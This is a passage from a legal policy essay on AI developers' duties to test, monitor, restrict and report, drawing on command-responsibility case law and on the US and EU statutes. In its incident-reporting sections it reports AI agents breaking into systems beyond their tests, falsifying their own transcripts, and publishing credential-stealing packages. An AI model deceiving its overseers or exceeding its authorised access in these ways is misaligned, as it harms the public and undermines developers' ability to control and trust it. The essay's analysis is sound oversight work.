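The figures also show how far apart the ICC judges were. A commander's failure that raised the risk of a crime from 2 percent to 3 percent would satisfy the test used by the judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba. It would fail Steiner's test, because there would be only a one-in-three chance that proper control would have prevented the crime. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison would not have required proof that the failure made a difference.

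A civil court could award each victim a third of their loss. Some American courts do something similar when a doctor's carelessness reduces a patient's chance of survival, but a California appeals court rejected the approach in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). A regulator can fine a developer for inadequate safeguards without identifying which 10 victims adequate ones would have saved.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

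Courts would need real figures to use this reasoning, and there are few good ones. In the largest experiment of its kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

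Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without them (6.6 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. The people with models did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

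The trial's comparison with internet users helps test the argument that the information was available elsewhere. A 1.4-fold increase would make AI responsible for roughly 30 percent of successes, too few for a victim to win on statistics alone. At the top of the range, the share would be about 62 percent, which would be enough. The trial therefore does not settle the question even for the models it tested. It also cannot show whether one developer's refusal would have mattered, because participants could switch freely between three companies' models.

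So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would probably have failed to detect even a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had also turned off the models' safety filters, so the results do not show how much those filters would have reduced the help. But the trial may understate the danger, since many participants had trouble getting useful answers and a more skilled user might have got more help from the same models.

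The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. In a lawsuit over a 2026 model, the developer could not rely on this trial to show that its model made no difference, nor could the claimant assume that the model made a difference just because it was newer. Either side would need a new experiment comparing people who used that model with people who had only the alternatives available at the time.

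## The duty to find out: testing before release and monitoring afterwards

A developer could run a comparison like that itself before it releases a model, and if it doesn't, a court may ask why. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an American product liability case, an insulation worker sued the companies whose asbestos products had made him ill. A federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert would know about its product and must test it, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". A company that never looked for an obvious danger therefore cannot use its ignorance as a defence.

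The large AI developers do test their models, so disputes will more likely be about whether they tested enough. One suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that GPT-4o passed. How much passing shows depends on the test, because a model can answer single questions about suicide well and still behave badly several hundred messages into a conversation.

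### Which abilities to test, and how hard to try

Nobody can test everything a general-purpose model might do, so a developer has to choose what to test. The most severe harms are an obvious place to start, followed by harms that users have already reported. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for severe harms that resembles the biology trial with novices. Some developers also name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Naming them before testing is useful because a company that sees the results first can always decide that they aren't alarming.

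Tests like these are barely relevant to most of the lawsuits so far. To find the dangers alleged in those cases, a developer would have to simulate long conversations with a user who is deluded or who keeps bringing up a shooting.

The effort behind a test matters as much as its subject. Suppose a model explains a dangerous step correctly in 2 percent of attempts. A tester who asks once will probably see it fail. A user who asks 100 times has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer, if the attempts are independent:

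1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's abilities. It includes repeated attempts, better prompts, extra tools and further training to strip out refusals. A court could reasonably expect a developer to put about as much effort into elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model would. The benchmark for a hosted model would be a persistent user who looks for ways around the safeguards, and for an open-weight model, someone who can retrain the model to remove them.

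A developer should also test again when something changes that could alter the result, such as new tools, more training or a newly published way around the safeguards. It should reconsider a release decision whenever a new finding contradicts the reason for it. If a company released a model because its tests indicated that the model could not help a novice make a pathogen, and a university later shows that it can, the earlier tests do not excuse the company for continuing to offer the model.

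### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

In March 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges that the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

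Industry custom is still evidence of reasonable care. A developer that skips a test all its rivals run will have to justify the omission, but running the same tests as everyone else is only a partial defence. Hand's warning that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care applies with particular force to AI, where a handful of companies set the custom while competing to release first.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider a rule that goes further than *The T.J. Hooper*. A developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophe would owe extra damages or penalties if it had not used a precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and its officers could be personally liable. The omission would have to be a plausible cause of the catastrophe. Without that condition, one company's expensive but useless precaution could become compulsory for the others.

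### What the statutes require

Three statutes now deal directly with testing by developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
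|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Those above 10^26 training operations | Those above 10^26 training operations |
| Testing | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document it | Publish and follow a framework describing the company's approach to testing, and summarise the results at release | The same, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles testing |
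| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Only the European law directly requires a developer to evaluate its model. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue writes its own framework, in which it chooses its danger thresholds, decides how to assess them and explains how it uses third parties. It must then follow that framework. The statute therefore makes it easier to punish a company for breaking its commitments than for making weak ones, though a claimant's lawyer could still compare an undemanding framework with a competitor's.

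An earlier version of New York's RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have gone further by requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests, for as long as they offered the model and for five years afterwards. The final text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such duty. Legislators also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

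Article 55 is short, and the details are in a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025. Developers that sign it agree to assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They agree to draw out a model's abilities as skilfully as a realistic wrongdoer could, to guard against the model hiding its abilities during a test, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. They must also revisit their assessment if something materially undermines it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. The code does not bind American judges, but a claimant could use it as evidence of what leading developers consider reasonable.

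The American threshold may already miss important models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training, which both state laws also count. A developer that has trained a model above the threshold still needs a framework, but neither statute requires it to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model below the threshold. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definition.

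Both state laws also concern catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge does not meet this definition, because it had too few victims and a person carried it out. Both laws expressly preserve other legal duties, so OpenAI could not defend a negligence claim merely by showing that it had complied with SB 53.

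Illinois has enacted its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set uniform national standards that include independent audits.

### What outside evaluators can see

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so a court would give more weight to a capable outsider's findings. How much more depends on what the outsider saw. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports earlier in 2026, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It had much fuller access that autumn, when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic could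 redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material.

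That is a reasonable commercial concern, but it means the public has to take METR's word for much of the argument. A court is better placed because it can make a company show documents to the other side under a confidentiality order.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Their independence will still be open to question. Ramakrishnan points out that evaluators depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation, and that many of their staff used to work at those companies and may still own shares. A judge deciding how far to trust an outside review should therefore ask whether the company could have cut off access after an unwelcome finding.

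### Why testing is not enough

Even honest and skilful testing will miss rare failures. Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with simulated suicidal users, and the chatbot never encourages suicide. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. The chatbot might therefore fail in up to about 0.3 percent of such conversations, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million real ones. A developer that tested properly could not be expected to know about these failures at launch, but it could be expected to know about them after months of use.

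A requirement to monitor is easiest to justify when a company is running its own agents. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its evaluation runs and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed, according to Tech Policy Press. They came from test environments that had been left unsealed because of what the company called a misunderstanding. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, but its review also shows that the evidence was available and that checking it did not intrude on any customer's privacy. A developer should have software check every run of its own agents and have people read whatever looks suspicious.

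### How many false alarms to expect

Watching users is much harder, because very few of them are dangerous. The following figures are invented, except the number of users, which is roughly ChatGPT's. Suppose 1.2 billion people use a chatbot in a year and 120 of them are planning an attack. A filter catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Reviewers read the flagged messages and pass 90 percent of the true cases and 1 percent of the false ones to investigators, who keep 90 percent of the true cases they receive and 2 percent of the false ones.

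| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Chance that a given person is planning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the filter | 119 | 1.2 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| After human review | 107 | 12,000 | About 1 in 113 |
| After investigation | 96 | 240 | About 2 in 7 |

A court should not treat the filter's flag as knowledge of a plan, because about 10,000 flags are wrong for every one that is right. The court could reasonably expect the company to have measured the filter's errors and tried to reduce them. False alarms are the better target, because catching every planner instead of 99 percent would find one more person, while cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent would spare more than a million people a review.

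At the second stage, the main issue is cost. If each flag takes five minutes to review, 1.2 million flags take 100,000 hours, or about 56 full-time reviewers. At $50 an hour that is $5 million, or roughly $47,000 for each planner the reviewers find. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed requiring a precaution when its burden is less than the harm's probability multiplied by the harm's size. By that measure, a large developer would struggle to show that $5 million a year was too heavy a burden. The court could also expect the reviewers to read the most alarming flags first.

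Investigation takes even less work, since seven people could handle it at an hour per case. At this stage a court could expect someone to read the account's history, look for named targets and access to weapons, and write down the reasons for the decision. It might also ask who could overrule the investigators. NPR quotes Tim Marple, who used to work in the OpenAI division that looks for threats, criticising the "moral hazard" of centralising authority over safety at such a company.

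Even this system misses 24 of the 120 planners, so an attack by someone it missed would not by itself prove negligence. Wilful blindness requires belief in a high probability, and the statistics alone would not give anyone that belief. But the cases that remain after human review are alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and the appeals judges in Strugar's case required no more than that.

Real filters may well be less accurate than this one, and attackers don't always discuss their plans with a chatbot. Those points would help a company that had never noticed a particular user, but not OpenAI so much in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the families say investigators had already found the threat credible.

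Banks have faced a similar problem for decades, since they screen huge numbers of innocent payments to find a few criminal ones. American law makes it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024 centred on such a failure, as Tech Policy Press notes. A legislature could impose a comparable duty on developers that host their models, and the volume of false alarms would not be a good reason to decide against it.

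### Finding the second account

The same arithmetic strongly supports watching for banned users who return. In the example, a person who reached the end of the investigation is nearly three million times as likely to be planning an attack as a random user, so finding that person's new account is far more productive than slightly improving the filter for everyone.

A company can start by matching details it already holds, such as payment details, phone numbers or device identifiers. Matches will sometimes be wrong because families and schools share computers, so a match should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban. A determined user will get past these checks, but a court could still expect a company to run them without requiring it to ask every user for a passport.

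### Where the developer cannot look

This reading intrudes on innocent people. In the example, employees read the messages of about 10,000 of them for each planner the filter catches. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and some would stop asking for help if they thought a stranger might read the conversation. A careful company would show its first reviewers only the flagged passage and reserve the full history for investigators. European data protection law requires such reading to have a lawful basis and to be proportionate.

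Some business customers buy access under zero-retention contracts, which oblige the developer to keep no record of their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital, for example, has good reasons to want such a contract. The developer can still run a filter while the model is answering, but nobody can review the conversations later for patterns. A court should not treat the missing records as a sign of bad faith, but it could expect the developer to check who the customer is and to require the customer to do its own monitoring. If the developer sold the same terms to anonymous individuals, a court would have more reason to suspect that it wanted to stay ignorant.

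A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model privately. So it is fair to expect long and demanding tests before release, on versions whose safeguards the testers have removed. What researchers discover later can still inform the developer's next release decision.

### The reward for not looking

Any of the records described so far could be used as evidence against the company that made them. Ramakrishnan accepts that a developer can use its testing to prove that it took care, but observes that the same records create "attack surface" for claimants' lawyers. The records can show that the model was capable of the harm and that the company knew it, which could lead to punitive damages. Courts can penalise a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but they rarely penalise one for never creating them.

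A company gains little by not looking for problems if a court asks what a reasonable developer would have found. This constructive knowledge test applies in negligence, and it would also apply under the Rome Statute's military standard, which the ICC reads as including a duty to find out. Constructive knowledge is not enough under the conscious disregard test or in an aiding and abetting case, so a company could still benefit from not looking.

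The reply is incomplete even in negligence law. Gabriel Weil, whose argument Ramakrishnan discusses, points out that a victim who proves the developer skipped a test must also prove that the test would have made a difference. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors had prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and the patient developed a fatal lung disease. The court held that when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of harm more likely, and that harm follows, that is enough to support a finding that the negligence caused it. This helps a victim whose injury is the kind the skipped test was designed to detect. But a company that should have known of a danger will still usually pay less than one that knew, because knowledge makes punitive damages likely.

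Strict liability would not remove the incentive either, because victims would still need test results and user logs to prove causation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If a criminal later uses the model in a cyberattack, victims will find it harder to prove which model was used than if the developer had hosted it and kept logs. The riskier form of release therefore makes it harder to hold the company liable. Under negligence, the company must weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release careless. Strict liability is worse on this point because it doesn't consider whether the release was careless.

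Mandatory testing is the most reliable solution, because failing to test is then a violation in itself and nobody has to prove what the test would have found. Ramakrishnan, who favours this kind of regulation, also suggests making developers pay extra damages if they injure someone after failing to investigate. The rule has to specify how thoroughly developers must test as well as what they must test, or a company can comply by testing badly.

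SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An executive who has received such a report can't easily claim never to have heard of the danger, which would otherwise be a defense under the conscious disregard test.

| Legal test | Does not looking help the company? | What reduces the advantage |
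|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge, as in aiding and abetting | Yes, unless it amounts to wilful blindness | Mandatory testing and record-keeping |
| Conscious disregard | Yes | Rules that put warnings in front of executives |
| Reason to know | Yes, if no alarming information was available | Mandatory testing and monitoring |
| Negligence, or "should have known" | A little, through lower punitive damages and harder proof of causation | Constructive knowledge, with relaxed proof of causation |
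| Strict liability | Not on fault, but it can make causation harder to prove | Mandatory record-keeping |

A legislature might also protect companies that test candidly. American law already offers similar protection for repairs. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a victim cannot use a company's repair of a product after an accident to prove that the product was defective, though most courts do not extend this protection to the company's investigation of the accident. Congress has given hospitals broader protection, making much of what they report to patient safety organisations confidential and unusable in most lawsuits. SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep developers' confidential risk reports out of public records requests, but neither stops a claimant from seeking the underlying documents in court.

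Shielding all of an AI company's internal safety records from use in lawsuits would be a mistake. If the protection covered reviewers' notes as well as test results, the Tumbler Ridge families would lose the evidence that OpenAI's own staff saw the danger, and a company could keep its worst decisions out of court by recording them in a safety file. A narrower rule would bar plaintiffs from using a test result to claim punitive damages, but only if the company had promptly reported the result to a regulator and taken reasonable steps in response.

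## The duty to act: restricting, correcting, withdrawing and reporting

Whether a company responded reasonably to a danger depends on what steps it could have taken and how burdensome each would have been. International law specifies some of the steps that military commanders must take. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to require their commanders to prevent breaches of the law of war by people under their control and, where necessary, to suppress the breaches and report them to the authorities. A commander who learns of a planned breach must take steps to stop it. If the breach has already happened, the commander must start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

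Spadaro notes that the Protocol sets out the obligations of states, while the tribunals' statutes deal with individual guilt. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander can be convicted for failing to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within their power. The appeal of Jean-Pierre Bemba showed that this duty has limits.

### What Bemba did and whether it was enough

In October 2002 Bemba sent troops from Congo into the Central African Republic to support its president. When he heard reports of murder, rape and pillage, he set up an inquiry, spoke to his troops, met a United Nations representative and later sent two fact-finding missions. His organisation also court-martialled some soldiers.

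The trial judges thought this was far from enough. Investigators in the first inquiry did not pursue reports of rape, and the inquiry led to the trial of only seven soldiers, for stealing minor items and small sums of money. The judges said Bemba could have done more, such as supervising his troops properly, dismissing offenders and keeping soldiers away from civilians. In November he had considered withdrawing the troops, but he did not do so until March.

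The three appeals judges who acquitted Bemba in ICC (2018) held that a commander does not have to use "every single conceivable measure". Commanders may weigh benefits against drawbacks and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work. A court has to consider what was possible at the time, without hindsight, and identify the specific steps that a diligent commander would have taken. It cannot simply compare the crimes with a list of measures the commander might have taken.

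The majority found seven serious errors in the trial judgment. The trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating crimes in a foreign country. They had never estimated how many crimes the troops committed, although a response that could not stop 500 crimes might be adequate for 20. They had also blamed Bemba for the failings of inquiries that he had set up but did not run. The majority held that a commander is responsible for such failings only if they were serious, he knew of them, and he had the practical means and the authority to correct them.

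The two dissenting judges, Monageng and Hofmański, would have upheld the conviction. They agreed that a commander's duty depends on his power, but thought that which measures are necessary and reasonable is mainly a question of evidence. Two of Bemba's missions had operated inside the Central African Republic, which suggested that he could investigate there. The dissenters also objected that the majority had demanded a concrete assessment of what Bemba should have done but had not made one, and had overturned the trial judges' findings after looking at a small part of the evidence.

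The majority seems to have stated the law correctly, but the dissenters also seem right that it was misapplied. A court judging an AI company should let it choose proportionate measures, but should examine closely whether those measures had any real prospect of working.

The judges also disagreed about motive. The trial judges had found that Bemba acted mainly to protect his organisation's image. The majority replied that a commander's concern for his troops' reputation does not make a measure less adequate, though he must still genuinely try to stop the crimes. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* sides with the dissenters, who thought the majority had exaggerated how much the trial judges relied on motive, and adds that motive can be relevant evidence.

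The Tumbler Ridge families similarly allege that OpenAI put its image ahead of safety. On the majority's reasoning, if banning the account was an adequate response, any worry executives had about publicity would not make it inadequate. If the ban was inadequate, evidence of that worry might help explain why they rejected the investigators' advice.

### Seven steps a developer can take

The table sets out a developer's main options, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

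| Step | What should trigger it | Main cost | When it is impossible or ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | The request is dangerous, alone or in light of earlier messages | Some legitimate users lose a useful answer | The user rephrases it, or has removed the safeguards from a downloaded model |
| Ban an account | Good evidence that the user is planning serious harm | An innocent user may lose work and access | The user runs their own copy |
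| Block the user's return | A ban for dangerous conduct | Mistaken matches and more collection of personal data | The user hides their identity or changes provider |
| Patch the safeguards | Users have found a repeatable way past them | Staff time, and often more mistaken refusals | The developer cannot find the cause, or users keep an old copy |
| Warn deployers | A fault may harm their customers before a patch is ready | The warning may reveal the weakness to attackers | The developer does not know who the deployers are |
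| Restrict a capability | Patches do not work and the possible harm is severe | Researchers and businesses lose a useful tool | The capability is inseparable from ordinary skills such as coding |
| Withdraw the model | Nothing lighter controls a severe danger | Every user loses the model and deployers' products may fail | The weights are already public |

A developer does not have to try these steps in order. If one person is planning an attack, withdrawing the model from everyone would be excessive, and banning that person and calling the police is much more likely to help. If thousands of people are using the same trick to get instructions for a weapon, banning them one at a time is inadequate. The developer could restrict the capability immediately while it works on a patch, then restore it later.

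Repeating a step that has already failed is also harder to defend. If a banned user returns within days, the developer has learned that closing the account does not keep that person out.

Withdrawing a hosted model is less drastic if the developer has a safer version ready. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable. Removing a model altogether is harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT that August, users complained and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Sudden withdrawal could also seriously disrupt a hospital that relies on the model. A careful developer would therefore keep an older version available and agree emergency procedures with its most important deployers.

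A government might order these steps if a developer refuses to take them. According to BillTrack50, the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public. It can delete its own download page, publish a safer version and ask other sites to remove their copies, but people who already have the old version can keep using it. The Bemba majority said that a commander cannot be blamed for failing to do what he had no power to do. That principle would excuse most failures to act after an open-weight release, so the law has to demand more care beforehand. A sensible precaution would be to host the model for several months before releasing the weights, to see how people misuse it while changes or withdrawal are still possible.

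### When to tell the police

A ban takes a tool away from a dangerous person but does nothing else to stop them. OpenAI declined to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account because it did not meet the company's standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*).

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister to explain why the company had not reported the account when it banned it in June 2025. She said OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). It had since made its criteria more flexible, she wrote, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and it would now report the same account. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and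 better detection of banned users who come back.

This is a significant admission, though it does not prove that the earlier decision was negligent. Companies should be able to improve their rules without conceding that the old ones were unreasonable. The timing is more awkward for OpenAI. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in use by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence. Rechecking the cases that had narrowly missed the old threshold would have been an easy precaution.

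The standard in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still requires the risk to be "imminent", though the company repeats there that its criteria are flexible. The shooting took place about eight months after the ban. Someone can have a credible plan long before an attack is imminent, and the police have more options if they hear about it early.

The word may partly reflect American privacy law. The Stored Communications Act lets the companies it covers give the government a user's messages without a warrant in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. If the Act does not apply to ChatGPT, which is disputed, OpenAI has more freedom to report a danger that is serious but not immediate.

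#### The case against a lower threshold

Geist, a Canadian law professor, would rather have more transparency from AI companies than more reports to the police. Caution about reporting is reasonable because a report compromises privacy and can bring armed officers to the door of someone who was writing a novel or having a breakdown.

Mistakes can also have lasting effects. In 2021 Google's filters flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

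The number of mistakes depends heavily on when a company reports a user. In the invented example of 120 planners among 1.2 billion users, reporting people after the first human review rather than after a full investigation would find 11 more planners but send the police to more than 11,700 additional innocent people.

A lower threshold might increase violence if people in distress stopped asking for help. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients had raised homicides by about 5 percent. This is only one study, and it covered therapists rather than chatbots, but it suggests that a duty to report can cause serious harm.

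These objections are strongest against reporting people before anyone has investigated them properly. They are weaker against dropping the requirement that a threat be imminent, because a company could report a plan that might be months away and still apply a demanding test of credibility.

#### Comparison with other reporting duties

Legislatures already require several professions and businesses to report suspected harm.

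| Who has the duty | What triggers it | Who hears about it | Must they look for cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists in California | A patient's serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | The victim and the police | No |
| Teachers and doctors in California | Knowledge or reasonable suspicion of child abuse | The police or child welfare services | No |
| Online services in the United States | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | No |
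| Banks in the United States | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves certain crimes | The Treasury's financial crimes unit | Yes |

Online services' duty to report abuse material is an imperfect model for chatbots. Abuse material is usually evidence of a crime in itself, but a violent conversation may be fiction, so reviewers have to judge what the user intends to do.

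Banks also have to judge ambiguous evidence. Their reports go to a specialist agency, and the law protects them from being sued for reporting. But banks can be punished for missing a suspicious transaction and lose little by reporting an innocent one, so they file millions of reports a year. If AI companies had the same incentives, they might send the police more reports than officers could investigate.

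A narrower duty would work better for threats of violence. It could apply once trained staff had investigated a user and found a credible threat to other people, even if the attack wasn't imminent or the victims weren't named. Reports would go to threat assessment specialists, who could check them against police and medical records where the law allowed. A company that reported in good faith would be protected from lawsuits. It would also have to publish its criteria for reporting and the number of people it reported, which would provide some of the transparency Geist wants.

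Such a law should probably not order companies to search every conversation for threats. In the United States, a court might treat a compulsory search as a government search, which could make the evidence unusable in a prosecution.

### Reporting incidents to regulators

Regulators can seldom stop an individual attack, but they need reports to find out whether a failure is likely to recur and whether other developers have the same problem.

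| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four types of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same four types | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents", including deaths to which a model directly or indirectly led | "Without undue delay" |
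| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Four types of incident, three of which do not require harm | 72 hours |

California's deadline is longer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The details of the federal bill come from *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. A rival federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

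#### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the intrusion may not have been reportable under the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, which rules out the three types of incident that require harm. The fourth type requires that the model used deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, that it did so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and that the incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

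In July, they thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had not set out to make them deceive it. They were less sure about deception, since the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* has since noted that some agents falsified their own transcripts, which makes deception much easier to argue. The third condition remains the hardest to meet, because the link between this intrusion and a future catastrophe is speculative.

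Arnold and Llerena make a broader objection, which is persuasive, that a regulator needs a report to work out how dangerous an incident was, but these laws require the developer to work that out before it has any duty to report. Even then, the report can contain very little. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description.

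OpenAI reported the intrusion to the European AI Office, although its duty to do so was uncertain. The EU Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, which apparently means physical property. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the duty has a firmer basis in the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, than in that of the unreleased prototype.

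OpenAI has not reported incidents consistently. In May, its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and OpenAI did not report the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents spent two months posting messages to one another on a dormant website. OpenAI reported that incident, but the Commission would not say when the report was filed.

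The European definition covers more downstream misuse than the American ones. If a chatbot helped a gunman kill someone in Europe, a regulator could argue that the model had indirectly led to a death. The same killing would not be reportable under SB 53, which covers misuse only if it causes a catastrophe.

#### Better reporting rules

The Institute for Law & AI wants California to require developers to report events they can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is harmed. Its proposal would also cover near misses, let the state investigate, and require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that last requirement, a duty to report known incidents would reward companies for not noticing them.

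Companies may still hesitate to give regulators evidence that claimants could later use. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests considering an aviation-style safe harbour from sanctions. A safe harbour from regulatory fines would be reasonable for companies that report promptly, provided victims could still sue.

The FRONTIER Act would fix part of the problem by requiring reports before harm occurs, but it would displace the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the Act has no protection for whistleblowers, so an employee could be sacked for reporting a danger to the government.

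### Who must hear the warning

None of these duties will help if employees who see a danger cannot act on it. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages. OpenAI and the families disagree about which executives then decided against calling the police.

Outsiders should not need a lawsuit to find out who decided whether to call the police. A company should name one senior person who can make that decision, and a deputy for when that person is away. Neither should need permission from the people responsible for sales or publicity. If either the senior person or the deputy rejects an investigator's recommendation, they should write down why, and the investigator should be able to ask for a second opinion from someone outside that chain of command.

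A warning about the company's own agents has to reach somebody who can stop the run. The engineer on duty should be able to stop a test on suspicion, with no penalty for a false alarm, because agents can do a lot of damage while staff try to reach an executive. Restarting the test should require a more senior decision. A company usually loses only a few hours of computing to an unnecessary pause.

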